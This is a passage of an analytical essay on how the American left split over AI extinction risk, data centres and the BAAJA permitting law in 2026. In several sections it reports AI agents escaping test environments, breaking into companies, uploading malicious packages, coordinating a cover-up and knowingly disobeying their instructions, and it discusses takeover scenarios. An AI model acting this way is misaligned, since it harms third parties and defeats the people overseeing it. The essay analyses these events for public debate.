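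He is right that these writers treated a description of how a model works as if it settled what it can do. His evidence about the left as a movement is weaker. Essayists and podcasters are easy to quote, but the left also includes teachers' unions, tenants' groups and people at zoning hearings, who were not ignoring AI. The journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the industry, launched a project with colleagues to track resistance to it, and told Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List* that the data centre protests cut across political lines. Within three weeks of his article, the Progressive Democrats of America and the American Federation of Teachers had signed the declaration.

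Kagan-Kans could answer that they signed a document that an AI safety organisation had organised, funded and largely shaped, as one would expect if the left had not written its own. That seems fair for long-term questions about advanced AI, but less so for AI at work, which unions had been bargaining over since at least the writers' strike of 2023.

Residents can stop a data centre without having an opinion on whether chatbots understand language, but a union negotiator needs a view on what the software can do. If members believe that AI is just autocomplete, it makes sense to wait for it to fail and then insist that employers rehire. If the software works, the negotiator should be asking now for retraining, shorter hours and a share of the profits, and each contract signed in the expectation of failure will make those demands harder to win.

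## The extinction debate and the split on the left, since September 2026

In the summer of 2026 it became harder to put off deciding what the software can do. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in late July, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their agents had also left their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies and Meta's into one. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) covers these admissions and another in September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into a German wiki and RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems case said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

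The Hugging Face attack was also bigger than OpenAI's first account had suggested. In late August, METR, a safety organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate, described some 1,200 agents working together. The agents had planned the attack and the cover-up on message boards they had set up, where they left tens of thousands of messages.

On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI research until the United States has strict safety rules, and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and he had not yet released the full text. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to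 count as artificial general intelligence.

Five days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views on X within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but the gap is still very large.

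Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready to listen because it had already turned against data centres, which pollsters date to February and March 2026. If he is right, a campaign about power bills and water helped a warning about extinction to spread. He also suggests that the warning spread through an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

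Neither explanation quite accounts for Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning and warned that "the world is in peril". Two other things had changed by September. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, and a senior colleague still working at Anthropic backed Coxon up. Leike's post was also less similar than Lichtenberg says. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products, a much weaker claim than that everybody might die.

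Politicians reacted within two days. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, who had led the fight to stop states regulating AI, called the risks frightening and said the industry needed guardrails.

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) had reported that all three men would appear. Several hundred people came. Sanders first said that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, then asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted Trump to act by executive order. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), he also wanted to cut China off from American chips.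 The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause.

Sanders and Bannon agreed about the danger, but Sanders's plan depends on China's cooperation, while Bannon's plan treats China as the enemy. A government could in principle combine the two approaches by using the chips as leverage in negotiations, though neither man seems to have proposed that.

### The argument on the left

Many on the left thought Sanders had been fooled. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, posted on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit", a publicity game technology executives had played for more than a decade. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI was supposed to kill literally everyone. Phillips quoted both of them in Jacobin and disagreed.

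Phillips concedes to them that Silicon Valley had already promised that cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse would change the world, and that people have predicted the world's end before, from overpopulation, grey goo and the millennium bug. The millennium bug is an odd example, because programmers spent years fixing it before the date arrived. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does eventually come. False alarms are a reason to check the next one carefully, and knowing that an industry benefits from an alarm is no substitute for looking at the evidence.

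He is right about that, and it is enough to answer Seymour, who infers from the executives' motives that what they say is false. But Phillips's own evidence supports a weaker claim than Coxon's. He cites the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of damage to the banking system, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which shifted its focus from ethical questions to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Bank failures are not extinction, and British ministers had political reasons for changing the institute's remit. Phillips in effect accepts this, since he says one can think AI is far more dangerous than skeptics allow without finding extinction especially plausible.

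Robinson's question is harder to answer. Axios reports that researchers worry that people could use AI to design biological weapons, or that a system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. These could lead to disaster, but nobody has shown that any of them would kill everyone.

Futrelle made the case for alarm in The Nation, one of the magazines that Kagan-Kans had accused of telling readers that chatbots only predict words. He compares the summer's reports to finding a cockroach in the kitchen, which usually means there are more. He was frightened because the agents were persistent and well coordinated, though he doesn't claim they were superhumanly clever, and because companies disclosed the damage late and in pieces. He calls for aggressive regulation, which the secrecy alone justifies, even for a reader who thinks extinction is absurd.

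The skeptics replied mainly by asking who benefits. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Natasha Lennard finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She declines to guess whether the executives believe what they say. Either way, she argues, a public that has to choose between apocalypse and salvation will stop asking about data centres and the military's use of AI.

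Emily Bender and Alex Hanna answered with a reading list, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). In it, they tell anxious readers that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent, and that politicians who should know better have accepted the industry's own story. They also repeat their book's claim that doomers and boosters are two sides of the same coin, arguing that both think powerful AI is inevitable. Sanders can't hold that view, because there would be no point in banning something inevitable.

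Timnit Gebru gave interviews that autumn to Wired and to the podcast The Nerd Reich. In the podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He said climate change would leave some people alive. She thinks men like Musk worry about extinction because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them, and that their warnings carry a hidden message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and disaster if anyone else does. She also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up the warnings because they wanted to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts.

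The hidden message fits the case Anthropic's supporters make for the company fairly well, but it fits Coxon badly because he left the supposed good guys and said they were part of the problem.

### What AI did that autumn

Two mathematical results in the autumn of 2026 should have ended the argument over whether AI is weak. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked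 on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

Skeptics have two standard explanations for impressive output, and neither works for these proofs. The first is that people read meaning into fluent text, but OpenAI supplied versions of both proofs that a computer can check step by step, and fluency doesn't affect that check. The second is that the model saw the answer during training, but no answer existed. Credit for the Navier–Stokes work is disputed, because a mathematician says that OpenAI took up a method he was already developing. Critics can therefore argue that people supplied some of the ideas, though that wouldn't make the proof any easier to find by stitching phrases together.

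People with nothing to sell also used AI for long software jobs. By October hobbyists were using it to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media reported that one of the hobbyists' main websites was closing because AI had broken the community around the work.

These results refute the claim about ability in "just autocomplete" and Bender and Hanna's description of the chatbot as a "parlor trick", but they do not affect the claims about training and understanding.

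### What is left of the skeptics' case

A machine can check proofs and reconstructed programs, so an AI system can try and fail thousands of times until it succeeds. Most work, such as a medical diagnosis or a decision about a welfare claim, can't be checked this way before anyone acts on it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November, Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions. An employer who gives AI systems work that requires them to be right every time is still making the mistake that skeptics describe.

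Progress is uneven even inside the AI labs. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The figure was 25% for writing the code that runs its models for customers.

This partly explains why the dispute persists. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a better search engine and can't see what the fuss is about, with an Anthropic scientist who watches unreleased models improve all day. The manager has learned something true about the product she uses, but it isn't evidence about the most capable systems. Likewise, a theorem proved by one of those systems wouldn't show that her company bought the right software.

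The complaint about the word "rogue" is almost entirely right. Bender and colleagues recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio which, they say, dispels the idea that OpenAI's models escaped containment. This goes too far, because the agents reached the open internet after people had told them not to, and they acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying. But people chose the restrictions, gave the agents their task and decided how much to disclose afterwards, and calling the agents rogue makes it easy to forget that people made those decisions.

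The claim that companies gain from fear still stands, but in a weaker form. Gebru says that OpenAI and Anthropic talked up the danger before selling shares, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell them. Both might be true at different times, but we can't test an explanation by watching what the companies do if it fits both a share sale and its cancellation. Lennard notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest wave of warnings, which counts somewhat against the idea that fear is marketing, although a few days of share prices don't show who gains over a decade.

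The criticism that holds up is that executives are happy to warn about AI as long as they give nothing up, as the fight over California's SB 1047 suggested two years earlier. Altman called for a slowdown within days of OpenAI releasing Astra. He can reply that if one company stops alone, its rivals will overtake it, which is why executives say they want the government to act. That is a real difficulty, but the argument would be more persuasive from companies that had supported binding rules when they had the chance.

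Contrary to Lennard's prediction, the talk of extinction in September did not make people forget data centres. Voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot in November.

### Takeover is a further claim

The case for catastrophe depends on AI being very capable and pursuing aims that people can't correct. The autumn's results greatly strengthened the first part. The evidence for the second is the summer's breakouts, which show something narrower than a bid for power. The agents at Hugging Face broke rules to find the answers to their assignment. That is worrying, because a system that treats every restriction as an obstacle could do great harm without seeking anything for itself, but it is still some distance from a system that sets out to displace people.

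Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant this as an impression, and no scale exists to measure it. To take over, a group of agents would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down, hold on to enough computers, and defeat governments that knew they were under attack. The agents in the incident did none of this, and all the hard steps could remain. Her stronger point is that future agents may hide their tracks better and companies may conceal incidents, so the public can't count on another clear warning. That is an excellent argument for letting outsiders inspect the laboratories, whatever one thinks of the percentage.

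The insiders' odds need the same care. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within ten years. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction without that deadline, and Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Newspapers tend to print these numbers side by side as though they were estimates of the same thing. None of them is based on past cases, because there are none. Axios explains that inside a laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while the public hears it as they would hear an airline give a 10% chance of a crash.

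The forecasters read the same arguments and many of them work together, so five of them agreeing is weaker evidence than it sounds. Skeptics can fairly say that the forecasts are judgments, but that doesn't make them worthless. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, who know the systems better than most of their critics do, signed a letter in July asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The case for testing doesn't depend on whether the risk is 10% or 1%, because nobody would license an airliner with either chance of crashing. The case for a permanent ban depends on the number much more, because a ban would give up whatever good a superintelligence might do.

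### What people told pollsters

Several pollsters asked about extinction in the weeks after Coxon's post. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll with similar findings, quite possibly the same survey. "Terrified" is Landymore's word, and people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

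At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm than about AI itself, a view closer to Gebru and Maréchal's than to Coxon's.

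The 73% can't be compared with the roughly 60% who had told earlier pollsters they were worried about losing control of AI, because the question was different. The Future of Life Institute's earlier polls can't serve as a baseline either, since they were about banning superintelligence, not fear of it. All the September figures were collected after the shock, so they can't show how much of the concern it caused.

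The one clear rise measured by a single organisation is in opposition to a nearby data centre. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that it rose from 42% in 2025 to 71% in October 2026. Most of that change probably came before September, since Gallup had already found 71% in March.

On policy, people wanted restraint, but less than pause campaigners ask for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. These answers are more consistent with compulsory testing than with a permanent ban, although someone who wants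 AI to develop more slowly may well want superintelligence never to arrive.

The same poll also bears on the distraction claim. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Three weeks of extinction headlines had not made jobs a lower priority, though people could again rate every danger highly, as in the Zurich experiments. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. Few thought either party handled AI better than the other, so neither had a clear advantage on the issue yet when the midterm campaign reached its last month.

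### The midterms and BAAJA

After the elections of 3 November, critics of the industry claimed a victory. Gil Duran, who hosts The Nerd Reich, called the results a "crushing blow" to Silicon Valley. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) described voters as rejecting the AI buildout and choosing representatives who want data centre moratoriums. The local ballots support the claim that voters rejected the buildout. The claim about moratoriums is less certain, because many winning Democrats had campaigned on the milder policy of making data centres pay their own way.

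A bill in Congress then tested which of the two demands the party meant. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) overhauls how federal agencies approve large energy projects. Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse and Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee had introduced it in September. Few of its provisions are about AI, but electricity is the biggest obstacle to building data centres, so Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill".

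| What the law does | The case for it | The case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up permits for power lines, solar farms and pipelines | Wind and solar farms need new lines to reach the cities | Gas will gain most, because many data centre companies prefer it |
| Makes large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need | They would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy | This is a token protection in exchange for a great many more data centres |
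| Makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit | Companies can invest without fearing the next administration | Trump's officials will decide which projects get permits for two more years |
| Narrows environmental reviews and restricts lawsuits | Projects won't wait for years | States, tribes and towns lose their means of objecting |

*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) attributes the $55 billion figure to Heinrich's office, which cited a consultancy. Heinrich is a sponsor of the bill, and nobody has had time to check the figure against events.

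The bill's supporters included the Trump administration, the American Petroleum Institute, the Business Roundtable, labour unions and the main trade groups for clean power. Whitehouse, a persistent campaigner on climate change in the Senate, told ABC News (*How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026) that the bill would end "data center free-loading". Most environmental groups opposed it. In *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), a letter to the Democratic leaders in Congress, 185 organisations said that companies were developing more than 189 gigawatts of gas power specifically for data centres, up from about 4 in early 2024. They also objected that the bill would weaken the power of states and tribes to block projects under the Clean Water Act. AI Now called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry.

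Within hours of the bill's release, Heatmap News reports, opponents on a call planned to link it to data centres in their publicity. The transcript of the call was leaked. Andrew Ng had accused AI's critics of picking whatever message alarms people, and this comes close to an example, since the bill also covers public transport and solar farms. But the connection was real. Heatmap News concluded that the bill would give data centres some help, contrary to what some supporters said, though it was not the unqualified gift that some opponents called it.

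The Senate passed the bill on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and most against. Trump signed it on 3 December. Geman (2026) wrote in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the fight "deeply divided Democrats".

### Where the coalition broke

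If the two arguments about AI's power explain which critics can work together, we would expect skeptics to refuse to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. We would also expect the alliance against data centres to hold in fights over a particular site, but break once someone offers a deal.

The first prediction held. The best-known skeptics stayed away from the Sanders bill and spent the month telling their followers that the industry had invented the fear behind it. Hanna and Bender went further after the midterms. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), they complained that voters had rejected data centres and leading Democrats had responded by growing closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups, whom the two call grifters. Bender and Hanna think both have fooled the party, whereas a pause campaigner would take its new attention to safety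 groups as a sign that it had finally understood the election.

The second prediction came true when Congress offered terms and the opposition split over them. Unexpectedly, belief in AI's power had little to do with who accepted. The Democrats who accepted mostly wanted clean energy and lower bills. Those who refused thought the terms would bring too much gas and pollution and take away too much local control. The dispute resembled earlier environmental ones, such as the one over the climate bill that Friends of the Earth would not support.

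The votes on BAAJA show how little the extinction argument determined which side people took. No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign against the bill, published the names of the 70 senators who voted on 16 November to move it forward. Cruz was among them, two months after calling the risks of AI frightening. Sanders, Warren and Murphy were not, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of only two Republicans who voted against. The senators most alarmed by superintelligence ended up nearer to AI Now, which thinks the promise of such machines mostly serves the companies, than to many of their own colleagues. They and AI Now could oppose the bill without agreeing about superintelligence. It is less clear whether the pause groups worked against the bill, though they had an obvious reason to, since it will bring more computers into use sooner.

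The closest parallel is with the fight over state AI laws in July 2025. That coalition looked likely to last until Congress offered some of its members a law they wanted, and BAAJA, though about energy, shows how such an offer works. Marsha Blackburn had helped to kill the moratorium to defend Tennessee's right to make its own rules, but she voted to advance BAAJA, which critics said would take that right away from states and towns. The sponsors had given Democrats who favoured clean power the transmission lines they wanted, and anxious voters a promise about electricity bills. A future Congress could make the same kind of bargain over AI itself, with two camps that already distrust each other.
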